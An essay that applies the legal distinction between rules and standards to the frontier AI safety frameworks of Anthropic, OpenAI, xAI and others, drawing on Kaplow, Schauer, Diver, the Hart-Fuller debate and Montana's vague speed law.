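# Rules and Standards in Frontier AI Safety Commitments

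## What a frontier safety commitment contains

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company states which model abilities it would consider dangerous, how it will look for them, and what it will do if it finds them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the companies that train them are called frontier developers. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its the Preparedness Framework; and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. The companies use these documents internally and also publish them, so outsiders can read what a developer has promised to do before the situation arises.

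The promises are conditional. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's explanation of the policy's 2026 rewrite, describes them as "if-then" commitments: if a model passes a certain level of skill in, say, biology, the company brings in stricter safeguards. Lawyers call such a clause a rule if the drafter settles its content in advance, and a standard if the drafter leaves the content to whoever applies it. Choosing between the two is harder than usual here because drafters are writing about models that nobody has built yet.

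### One commitment, link by link

The commitment on AI help with biological weapons is a good one to trace, since most frameworks cover it and the two oldest describe it at length.

A frontier safety commitment starts from a harm it aims to prevent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In biology, the specific fear is that terror attacks with known agents will become more likely and more frequent. Trained specialists could make some of these agents long before language models existed, so the worry is how many more people could make them with a model's help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, adds that there is no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate.

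A company needs a condition it can check before any attack happens to tell whether its model makes attacks more likely. This condition is called the trigger. Most developers use a capability threshold, which is a trigger defined by what a model can do rather than, for instance, how much computing went into it. Anthropic's threshold was CBRN-3 (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). A model reached it if it could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it. OpenAI's nearest equivalent, called High, requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, measured against what the same novices could manage using the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed year, the baseline would rise as AI tools spread, and each new model would seem to add little.

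The next component is the evaluation, a structured attempt to find out what a model can do. Evaluations in biology can take different forms. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models, Anthropic evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet by running trials of how much it helped novices, giving it tasks in automating the acquisition of pathogens, and asking it a public set of laboratory questions.

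Full testing is slow, so under version 2.2 Anthropic reserved it for a model "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. A model met that description if six months had passed, during which better prompting and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) would have accumulated, or if effective compute had risen fourfold. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, and effective compute also gives credit for better methods. Effective compute has grown by a factor of K if a new model does as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have done with K times the training compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, gives an example in which three times the compute, used with algorithms three times as efficient, makes a ninefold increase in effective compute. The figure is estimated from past trends. In 2025 Anthropic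 called the method of tracking effective compute an open research question and kept the right to use another metric instead.

In the full assessment, Anthropic had to set out the plausible routes to harm and test the model for the skills each one requires. It also had to try hard to draw out those skills, a step called elicitation, using versions of the model without the training that makes it refuse. Then it had to forecast how far the results might rise before the next round of testing. Anthropic had to show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold, and if it could not, it would treat the threshold as crossed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the final decision.

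In May 2025, Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, although it said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes the step as a precaution that the company's policy allowed.

The safeguards were called ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3, and covered deployment and security. For deployment, Anthropic ran classifiers, separate models that read prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons information, and it paid outsiders to find ways around them. The security measures protected the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the classifiers. Anthropic counted more than 100 security controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave the secure systems. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long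 time to copy them out and would be more likely to be caught.

The last part of a commitment is what the developer will do if the safeguards are not ready. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set out escalating responses. The company would first take interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers or handing a subject over to a weaker model. If those failed, it would replace the model with a less capable one or, if the shortfall was in security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model of comparable or greater capability until it met the ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic added that the stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary". OpenAI had not specified safeguards for its higher biological threshold, Critical, which a model would reach if, for example, it could help an expert create a novel agent as dangerous as the worst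 known ones. OpenAI committed instead to halt further development until it had specified them. Of the twelve frameworks that METR examined, nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight contained conditions for halting development.

Nearly all of this happens inside the company, so outsiders depend on what it publishes. A system card accompanies the release of a model and reports its capabilities and the results of its safety tests. A risk report, as Anthropic has defined it since 2026, appears every three to six months and is not tied to any one release. It covers all the publicly deployed models together, and certain models in internal use, and sets out how capabilities, threats and safeguards combine, what risk remains, and whether the company thinks the benefits justify it.

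### Precise and loose wording

Any link in this chain can be worded precisely or loosely. For the trigger, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, went furthest in using numbers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the main developers' frameworks and found that most thresholds were qualitative. xAI, however, set a limit that its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal set about biology and chemistry. That threshold is easy to apply, but it measures how often the model answers, whereas CBRN-3 concerns what the model could do for somebody who got it to answer. The institute also found that xAI had not connected the figure to any particular threat scenario or safeguard.

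For each link, the table pairs a more precise wording with a looser one. The two often come from the same company, and sometimes from the same document.

| Link | More precise | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | OpenAI: thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Anthropic, 2026: "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" |
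| Trigger | xAI, according to the Future of Life Institute: an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted questions | Anthropic, 2025: the ability to "significantly help" people with basic training |
| Test | Anthropic, 2025: full testing after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of improvements | Anthropic, 2025: "strong evidence" that the model lacks the skills |
| Safeguard | Anthropic, 2025: an expected 5–10% of employees in security or related work | Anthropic, 2025: "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the weights |
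| Consequence | OpenAI: halt further development until Critical safeguards exist on paper | Anthropic, 2025: "act promptly" to bring interim risk down to acceptable levels |

Some entries in the middle column are less exact than they look. "Halt" is clear enough, but OpenAI itself decides when a safeguard meets the Critical standard. Microsoft deliberately chose loose, qualitative thresholds because, according to a passage that METR reproduces, they leave room for different models and contexts while understanding of the risks is still immature.

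### From voluntary promise to partly legal duty

METR introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September of that year. OpenAI followed on 18 December with a beta version that it called a "living document" (OpenAI, 2023). At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The Future of Life Institute compared versions up to September 2025 and found no framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

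These commitments were voluntary at first, but legislators then drew on them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that covers how they define and assess their capability thresholds, but it leaves the choice of thresholds to them. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices align with the Californian and European requirements.

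OpenAI has since suggested applying the same if-then structure to the whole industry. InfoCom reported in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that OpenAI's leaders proposed shared capability limits, and that each company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed one. They left open who would enforce the limits.

### Writing triggers for models that did not exist

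Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice, which accompanies the AI Act, must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This tier is difficult to draft because it requires describing, in measurable terms, a model that the company does not have.

Measured capability changes within months, which makes this harder. On 15 April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its evaluations showed that even its most advanced models, with no safeguards in place, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Sixteen and a half months later, on 1 September 2026, the company judged in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the framework's two levels. By then OpenAI had already decided to replace the framework. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting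 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company said in August that the framework, most of which it dated to December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

The systems themselves also changed. Anthropic recalled in 2026 that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it drafted its first policy. By the time of the rewrite, they could browse the web, run code, operate computers and carry out long sequences of actions without supervision. Someone writing a precise test for a dangerous model in 2023 would most likely have written one for a dangerous chatbot.

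In its 2023 policy, Anthropic defined only the current safety level and the next one, and promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", a line quoted in a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. This is a sensible way to put off guessing about later levels, but it depends on each new definition being ready on time. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 while its published policy still had no definition of ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. By July 2026 Anthropic had stopped trying to write the tests in advance, explaining that it could not yet say in highly specific detail which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough.

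The wording of a commitment matters when a company drafts it, applies it to a model, and revises it, as a minor clause in Anthropic's policy shows. The 2023 version called for evaluations every three months. Anthropic finished its next round three days late, and because the clause gave a number, the company could tell that it had missed the deadline and said so publicly. In October 2024, according to its version log (Anthropic 2026), the company extended the interval to six months, reasoning that a rushed deadline produces worse testing. It also clarified the definition of the interval, which had been ambiguous despite the number.

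CBRN-3 worked differently at the second of these moments. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without having decided whether the model could "significantly help" a novice. Whichever way the company had decided, outsiders would have had no date or score to check its judgment against.

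## Rules and standards as lawyers distinguish them

Anthropic's old clause on testing every three months had a settled meaning when the company published it, apart from some doubt about when the interval began. The company's threshold for help with biological weapons used the phrase "significantly help", and nobody had to decide what that meant until there was a model to judge. Lawyers have long debated this difference in when meaning is decided, using examples such as speed limits and dogs in restaurants, and most of their conclusions apply to AI companies too.

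### Before people act, or after

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) defines a law as a rule if its content is set before people act, and as a standard if its content is set afterwards. A speed limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule, because the legislature has already decided how fast is too fast. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, because an officer, and later perhaps a jury, decides that after somebody has driven. Kaplow was mainly interested in cost. Rules usually cost more to write, and standards cost more to interpret.

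Somebody still has to apply a rule after the event. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) describes a police officer who enforces a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. She has to find out how fast a car was going, but she has no say over which speed is unlawful or which speeders deserve to be let off. If her instructions were only to "ensure safe driving", she would decide those things too. A rule therefore leaves only the facts to be settled when a case arises, while a standard also requires somebody to decide what ought to count as a breach.

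Schauer treats the distinction between rules and standards as a continuum, and most drafting falls somewhere between the two ends. A clause that tells drivers to keep to a reasonable speed and never exceed 65 sets the upper limit in advance but leaves drivers and courts to judge what speed is reasonable below it.

In law, the people who set a rule's content in advance are usually not the people who give a standard its content afterwards. A company with a safety framework does both. Anthropic wrote the words "significantly help" and also decides whether Claude does so. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic asks developers to make strong arguments for safety instead of passing tests fixed in advance, and concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks the best remedy is probably for third parties to determine which arguments are adequate, as a court would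 in Kaplow's scheme. Without them, the company that wants to release the model decides what a standard in its safety framework means.

### Cases that fit the words and miss the purpose

A drafter who settles content in advance has to generalise about cases that nobody has seen, and some of them will not fit. Schauer's example is the minimum driving age of sixteen, which is meant to keep irresponsible people from driving, although age is only a rough guide to responsibility. The limit is over-inclusive, meaning that it catches harmless cases such as careful fifteen-year-olds, and under-inclusive, meaning that it misses harmful ones such as reckless forty-year-olds. Legislators know this when they choose the age. Schauer adds that even a rule that fits its purpose perfectly may go wrong later, in circumstances that its drafters could not have imagined.

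Schauer argues that a generalisation is a rule only if people follow it even in cases where doing so doesn't serve its purpose. Suppose a well-behaved guide dog arrives at a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign. If the manager lets the dog in because the reason for the sign doesn't apply, the sign was only a rule of thumb, to be followed when it gives the right answer. If the manager keeps the dog out because it is a dog, the sign is a rule. Schauer calls such a generalisation "entrenched". He also describes a middle position, in which the manager decides each case on its merits but counts the value of a firm policy as one of them.

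In 1958 the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated the nature of law in the *Harvard Law Review*, and Hart used the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) retells the exchange. Hart held that such a rule has a core of clear applications, such as ordinary cars, and around it a "penumbra" of cases where the wording doesn't settle the answer and a judge has to use discretion. Schauer thinks Hart almost certainly got the idea for the example from a 1931 case about whether an aeroplane was a vehicle under a law against moving stolen vehicles between states.

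Fuller asked what should happen if a group of patriots wanted to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, so it belongs to the core on Hart's account. Fuller thought it far from clear that the rule should keep the truck out, and concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing its purpose. Decision Science News, a blog on decision-making research, explains the likely reasoning. If the ban exists to keep visitors safe, a memorial doesn't endanger them as a car driving through the park would.

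If Fuller is right without qualification, Kaplow's distinction is hard to maintain. Anyone applying a rule would have to consult its purpose every time, so its content would always be settled after the event, as a standard's is. A park keeper can turn away a hundred cars without thinking about the purpose of the ban, which seems to support Hart, although Fuller could reply that these cases are easy only because everyone already understands what the ban is for. I think Schauer's notion of entrenchment resolves the problem better. People can decide to follow the words even in the rare case where doing so doesn't serve the rule's purpose, and legal systems vary in how firmly they do this. A reader therefore cannot tell from the text alone how rule-like a clause is, and also needs to know what the people in charge do when they dislike the result of following the text.

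Anthropic had a small case of this in 2024. Its first policy named placeholder tasks for testing how well a model could work on its own. The company replaced those tasks without amending the policy, and later reported that, because of an ambiguity in the text, it may have needed to amend it. Its defence was close to Fuller's. It argued that the new tasks better measured what the policy was meant to test, whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours.

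Schauer notices that making an exception to a rule seems more modest than extending it. An official who extends "No dogs allowed" to bears and pigs seems to claim much more authority than one who lets in a guide dog, because the first is forbidding something the text did not forbid. I expect outsiders to feel the opposite when a company interprets its own safety framework. Anthropic mainly burdened itself when it switched on ASL-3 early for Claude Opus 4, whereas a company that waived a threshold because it judged a model harmless would put other people at risk if it was wrong.

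### Diver's three tests

Rules can fail in ways other than misfit. Colin Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) sets out three qualities to look for in a rule. A rule is transparent if its words have well-defined meanings that everyone concerned accepts. It is accessible if people can apply it to a real situation without too much effort. It is congruent if it produces the behaviour the policymaker wanted.

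Diver applies these to the retirement of airline pilots. The policymaker wants a pilot to stop flying when the expected cost of the accidents he might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. One option is to ban anyone from flying a commercial aeroplane after his sixtieth birthday, as the American rule did. Another is to ban any pilot who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". A third is to publish tables that combine age, experience, hours flown, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements, and to disqualify anyone whose combination appears in them.

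The birthday version is the most transparent, but it grounds many pilots who should keep flying and may let some fly who should not. The "unreasonable risk" version seems to match the aim, but different people will read it differently. The tables may separate safe pilots from dangerous ones quite well, but they are hard to use. Diver found no fourth version that avoids the trade-off. Exempting "reasonably healthy" sixty-year-olds brings back the vagueness. Exempting those who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes tests for the wrong thing.

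First impressions of a clause can mislead on all of these qualities. "Unreasonable risk" looks accessible because it is short and easy to remember, but applying it may take as many separate inquiries as the tables do. If everyone in aviation had come to use "unreasonable risk" to mean "older than 60", the phrase would be as transparent as the birthday rule. Diver therefore suggests giving a sample of the rule's audience hypothetical cases and recording how often they agree with each other (transparency), how often they agree with the policymaker (congruence) and how long they take (accessibility). He rightly calls these measures expensive proxies, but they make the three ideas concrete.

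The experiment would suit a safety framework well. One could give a dozen biosecurity specialists the same test results for one model and ask each whether the model "significantly helps" a person with an undergraduate science degree. The share who agreed would be good evidence of how predictable that threshold is. Anthropic's older trigger for full testing, a fourfold rise in effective compute, would probably resemble Diver's tables more than his birthday rule, because the number is clear but whether a model has reached it has to be estimated.

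### Four distinctions that are easy to confuse with this one

Whether a requirement is a rule or a standard does not determine how strict it is. A retirement age of ninety for airline pilots would be a rule, but it would restrain hardly anyone. For the most capable models, Anthropic's 2026 recommendations call for a strong argument that neither a developer's products nor a stolen copy of the weights would do much to help anyone cause a catastrophe, even a team backed by a leading state. This standard is extremely strict, though no developer can know beforehand which argument will meet it. When Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six, the requirement became more lenient but remained a rule. Making a promise vaguer does not by itself weaken it, but only postpones the decision about what it requires, though critics who say that a company has weakened a promise this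 way may turn out to be right.

Whether a clause binds anyone is separate from how definite its content is. A sign that advises drivers to take a bend at 35 miles an hour has fixed content but no force. Kaplow's definition makes it a rule, but Schauer would call it a rule of thumb, since nobody has to follow it against their own judgement. Similarly, Anthropic says the goals in its published Frontier Safety Roadmap are not hard commitments, yet some are definite enough to mark as complete. In April 2026, for example, it announced that it had completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. By contrast, OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it does not deploy a model that has reached its High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. The company presents that as a commitment, but decides later what counts as "sufficiently".

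Kaplow separated the distinction between rules and standards from the one between simple and complex laws. Diver's pilot examples include a simple rule (the birthday), a complex rule (the tables) and a simple standard (unreasonable risk). A drafter can make the standard complex by listing factors to consider, such as the pilot's age, alertness, skill and experience. Diver thought such lists add little transparency when nobody has defined the factors or said how much weight each carries.

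Numbers cause the most confusion, because people tend to assume that a clause with a number in it is a rule. "No dogs allowed" is a rule without a number. So is Diver's deliberately absurd example that nobody whose surname ends in a vowel may be a pilot, which is transparent but useless. OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion risks outside the framework. This is close to a rule, although it has no number, because it settles in advance that a model's persuasiveness cannot trigger a threshold. Conversely, OpenAI's definition of severe harm contains figures, but the company applies it before any harm has happened, so somebody has to judge whether the harm could occur. Anthropic's threshold for AI that doubles the expected rate of AI progress also contains a number but takes a good deal of judgement to apply.

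### Montana's daytime speed law

Montana once regulated driving speed by a standard, although textbooks use speed limits to illustrate rules. According to *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*, an article by the local radio station KMPT, the state's "reasonable and prudent" law applied from 1955 until a national limit of 55 miles an hour took effect in 1974, and it returned in 1995 after the national limit ended.

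*Speed restrictions* in the Montana Code Annotated (1997) required drivers to proceed in a "careful and prudent manner" and no faster than was "reasonable and proper" for the conditions where they were driving. They had to allow for the traffic, the state of their brakes, how heavy the vehicle was, the road's slope, width and surface, and anything that blocked their view. The section's heading was "basic rule", although its daytime limit was a standard. At night the section set limits of 65 miles an hour on completed interstates and 55 on other roads outside towns. Night began half an hour after sunset, so the limit changed from a standard to a rule at a definite minute.

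In March 1996 a Montana highway patrolman followed Rudy Stanko's new Camaro for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles an hour, according to the Montana Supreme Court's *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998). It was daylight, and the road was dry and nearly empty, but it was also narrow, with no shoulders, some hills and curves, and occasional frost bumps. The patrolman thought 85 was unreasonable there and wrote a ticket, though he pointed to nothing else unsafe in Stanko's driving. Stanko, who was fifty and said he drove 50,000 miles a year and had never had an accident, thought his speed was fine. Two successive juries convicted him.

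On appeal, the judges asked the state's Attorney General what speed would have been reasonable at that place, and he could not give a number. One judge then asked at what speed a driver could be sure of obeying the law in ideal conditions, with a new car, good brakes, a clear day, a dry road and light traffic. The Attorney General replied that it depended on the place, the officer's discretion and the driver's own judgement. The roughly 190 officers who patrolled the state's roads had no specific guidelines on what speed was unreasonable.

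The court voted four to three to strike down the part of the law that made it an offense to drive faster than was reasonable and proper, under the constitutional doctrine that a criminal law is void if it is too vague. The law did not give ordinary drivers fair notice, because they could not know beforehand which speed would break it. The legislature had also left a basic question of policy, how fast is too fast, for police officers, judges and juries to decide case by case, which invites arbitrary enforcement.

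The statute's list of conditions did not save it, for much the reason Diver had given fifteen years earlier. The court observed that the legislature had not said how to weigh the factors or which took priority. In Stanko's case, the traffic, the car and the dry surface favored a higher speed, while the width, the hills and the frost damage favored a lower one. To work out a reasonable speed, a driver would have had to compare how far he could see with how far his car needed to stop. Highway engineers normally do that calculation and post a speed limit based on it.

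Chief Justice Turnage dissented, noting that the law had stood since 1955 and that other drivers had apparently had no trouble understanding it. This point is weaker than it seems, because if KMPT's dates are right, the national limit had displaced the daytime standard for about half of that period. Justice Regnier's dissent, which Justice Gray joined, is harder to answer. He wrote that a person whose conduct a law clearly covers cannot complain that it is vague for others, and he thought the law clearly covered driving 85 on that road. The patrolman had testified that at such a speed Stanko could not have stopped for something just over the crest of a hill, and ranchers used the side roads to bring hay to their cattle. On this view, a standard can give good notice to someone whose conduct is far enough from borderline, but the majority thought Stanko's conduct was borderline.

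The court ruled out punishing people for speed alone without telling them which speed was illegal. It did not condemn standards in general, and noted that the state could still punish people who lost control or endangered others under its reckless and careless driving laws, which are also standards. A plausible reason for the difference is that a driver who skids across the road can tell that something has gone wrong, but nothing happens at 80 or 85 miles per hour to show that the speed has become unreasonable. Fair notice is hardest to give when the thing being regulated varies smoothly and nothing visible marks the point where it becomes dangerous. AI capability is often like that, and a model can be slightly better at biology than the last one with no clear sign that it has become significantly helpful.

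The legislature adopted numerical limits the following year and kept the old standard as well. The later *Speed restrictions* section of the Montana Code Annotated sets the limit on most public highways other than interstates at 70 miles an hour by day and 65 by night. A driver may exceed the limit by ten miles an hour to pass another vehicle in a designated passing zone on a two-lane road, but must drive below the limit when conditions make that speed unreasonable.

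When a company writes a clause for itself, the need for notice falls on different people. Stanko had to guess how a patrolman would judge his driving, but OpenAI interprets its own clause. Regulators, customers, rival companies and the public have to guess what the developer will do. This could change as frameworks acquire legal force. Under California's SB 53, a developer accused of not having "sufficiently minimized" a risk might argue, as Stanko did, that the wording is too vague to give fair notice. That would be an odd argument from the company that chose the wording, and the Montana court was applying a test for criminal laws.

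Arbitrary enforcement also takes a different form. Montana had 190 officers who might disagree with each other. At a developer, one person or a small group makes the final decision, so the concern is that decisions will vary from one release to the next, when commercial pressure may have changed, and that companies will interpret "sufficiently" differently.

### Real clauses on the line

The companies' commitments cover most of the range between rule and standard. The table lists eight clauses roughly in order, starting with those closest to a rule. The xAI entry paraphrases a limit as reported by the Future of Life Institute. The quotations are exact.

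| Clause | Developer and version | Part of the commitment | What somebody must still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry | xAI, in force by September 2025 | Trigger | Which answers count, once xAI has fixed the questions |
| "during development, irrespective of deployment plans" | OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | When safeguards must be ready for a Critical model | Whether the model is Critical |
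| "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" | Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Safeguard | How to compare one set of classifiers with another |
| "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)" | Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Trigger | Whether models could replace the whole research staff |
| "at least one expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested external party" | Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Outside review | Whether a reviewer has these qualities |
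| "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Trigger | How much of a specialist's work the model can do |
| "make a strong argument" | Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Safeguard, as a recommendation to the industry | Which arguments are strong |
| "sufficiently minimized" | OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Safeguard | How much remaining risk is acceptable |

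Some of these positions are debatable. xAI's limit comes first because very little is left to judgment once the question set exists. Whether the answer rate measures the danger is a separate question. The clause on outside review is half rule and half standard. "At least one" is a rule that anyone can check by counting, but the five adjectives after it are the sort of unweighted list that Diver and the Montana court both found unhelpful.

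Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy combines a rule-like trigger for automated AI research with a standard for the safeguards. One way for a model to reach the threshold is to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. The clause is not a pure rule, because somebody still has to judge whether the replacement would be complete, but it does settle the meaning of "competitive" in advance. For safeguards at the same threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that several kinds of catastrophe are unlikely, and it lists measures that the argument will "likely" require. It gives no comparable cutoff for when an argument is strong enough.

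For ordinary biological weapons, the same document does the reverse. The trigger is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic training, which is a standard. Anthropic's own planned safeguard includes classifiers at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers it deployed. This promise has no number in it, and people may argue about how to measure robustness, but because it refers to a system that already exists, the company cannot later claim it meant a much weaker filter.

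Anthropic introduces the factor of five with "i.e.", so it defines the word before it. In the neighbouring threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, the company gives figures and particulars only as examples. The world-leading specialists whom the model might replace are few in number, "e.g., hundreds". The well-resourced team that would use it is "for example" one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. The comparison is with a world that has, "e.g.", only the best AI models of 2023. These examples help a reader a great deal and make the clause more transparent in Diver's sense, but they do not settle its content. Anthropic could decide next year that the relevant specialists numbered in the low thousands without contradicting its text.

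OpenAI's framework combines rules and standards differently, using a rule for when safeguards are required. A model that reaches High needs them before the company deploys it, and a model that reaches Critical also needs them during development. At both levels, a standard governs how good the safeguards must be. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the safeguard wording "super vague" and objects that sufficiently minimizing the risk would be the right requirement for any dangerous capability at any level. The objection is correct about the wording, since the same phrase would fit a model that could help with one poisoning and a model that could help with a pandemic.

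OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Because the 2025 text fixes when the duty to have safeguards begins, OpenAI could not put it off by saying that it had no plans to release the model yet. An outsider who knew only that Astra had reached Critical would know that the duty had begun, but would have to take OpenAI's word on whether the safeguards were sufficient to meet it.

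## When it pays to fix the content in advance

In 2025, OpenAI decided when a Critical model would need safeguards but left open what would make them sufficient. It could have settled both questions then, or split the work differently. Legal economists have tried to determine when settling a question early is worth the effort, starting with the costs of each choice.

### Paying once or paying every time

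Somebody has to work out what a norm requires sooner or later, as Kaplow (1997) illustrates with water pollution in *General Characteristics of Rules*. A legislature that wants to list the substances nobody may release into the water supply has to pay for studies of which ones are dangerous and in what amounts. If it instead bans the release of "hazardous substances", it saves that money for the time being, but each factory has to investigate its own waste and guess what a court would think of it. A court that hears a case then has to look into the same question again.

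The legislature drafts a rule once, but a clear list saves effort every time somebody consults it. Rules therefore work best when an activity is frequent and its instances are similar. Kaplow mentions dry cleaning, where many small shops dispose of the same fluids and few could study the effects. If hardly anybody uses a chemical, most of the situations a drafter would have to foresee never come up, so a standard wastes less work.

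The number of decisions matters here, and the number of disputes can be a poor measure of it. A good rule may produce thousands of lawful disposals and no lawsuits. People also comply more with a norm that they can learn easily. They are less likely to avoid permitted conduct out of fear, or to go ahead with prohibited conduct in the hope that a court will side with them. Kaplow thinks this can hold even if a court applying the standard would draw finer distinctions than the rule does, because people cannot be guided by distinctions they did not foresee.

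He adds that detail has the same benefits in private contracts and in the internal organisation of firms. A voluntary safety framework is a bit like both, so the argument should apply to it too.

Suppose a rule costs 100 to draft and 1 to apply to each decision, while a standard costs 20 to draft and 9 to apply. The rule costs 80 more to draft but 8 less to apply each time, so the total costs are equal after ten decisions.

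| Case | Cost of the rule | Cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 decisions | 105 | 65 |
| 10 decisions | 110 | 110 |
| 16 decisions | 116 | 164 |
| 16 decisions, with a full redraft of the rule after the eighth | 216 | 164 |

In the last row, a change in the world forces a full redraft, and the rule costs 216 against the standard's 164. The rule would still cost less if the drafter could amend it for less than 48 instead of starting again. If the rule has a probability *p* of surviving all sixteen decisions, and otherwise needs the full redraft, its expected cost is 216 − 100*p*, which is lower than the standard's as long as *p* is above 52%.

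If a rule fails with only eight decisions left, the drafter should replace it with a standard, which would cost 92 over those decisions, rather than a second rule, which would cost 108. By this reasoning, Anthropic's move in 2026 away from tests fixed in advance makes sense if the company expected each generation of tests to last for only a few models.

The answer also differs between parts of the same commitment. A developer probably decides only a few times a year whether a new model has crossed its biological threshold, and each case is unlike the last because the model, the testing methods and the threats have all changed. Anthropic's limit on how fast data can leave its secure systems applies to every transfer, every day, and transfers resemble one another. Considering only the effort involved, one would write a standard for the threshold and a rule for the transfers, which is roughly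 what Anthropic did.

Cost also depends on whether companies share the drafting. Suppose twelve companies face three decisions each. A company drafting alone would spend 103 on a rule or 47 on a standard, so each would choose a standard, for a total of 564. One shared rule covering all 36 decisions would cost 136. This supports industry-wide limits of the kind that OpenAI's leaders have proposed, provided the companies' models are similar enough for one rule to fit. Microsoft seems to doubt that they are, since it wanted thresholds that leave room for different models and contexts.

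### Waiting for information

A drafter who is unsure what the rule should be can start with a standard, learn from the first cases, and write the rule later. Courts do this through precedent, which Kaplow describes as partially converting a standard into a rule. Anthropic did something similar when it defined its future classifiers by the robustness of the first ones it deployed.

Kaplow is sceptical of waiting, though. Until a court sets a precedent, people lack the guidance a rule would have given them, and by then the court often knows little more than it did at the start. A single case is only one data point, and a study usually provides more information sooner. He also points out that rules can change. Tax codes and environmental regulations are detailed and often revised, but they still guide people between revisions.

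The invented figures support him surprisingly well. Suppose there will be 40 decisions, and that after the eighth everybody will know whether a rule written today was right. Writing the rule now costs 140 if it was right and 240 if it was wrong. Waiting costs 224: 92 to use the standard for the first eight decisions, and 132 to write a rule and use it for the other 32. Waiting has the lower expected cost only if the chance that today's rule is wrong exceeds 84%.

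That calculation ignores any harm the wrong rule does before somebody replaces it. Suppose the rule has an even chance of being wrong, and a wrong rule does damage that the standard would have avoided at each of the first eight decisions. Waiting then becomes the better choice once the damage at each decision exceeds 8.5, which is less than the cost of applying the standard once. A mistake about a model that can help with biological weapons could do damage vastly greater than any drafting cost. For the gravest risks, drafting costs hardly matter, and the choice depends on which wording leads to fewer and less serious mistakes.

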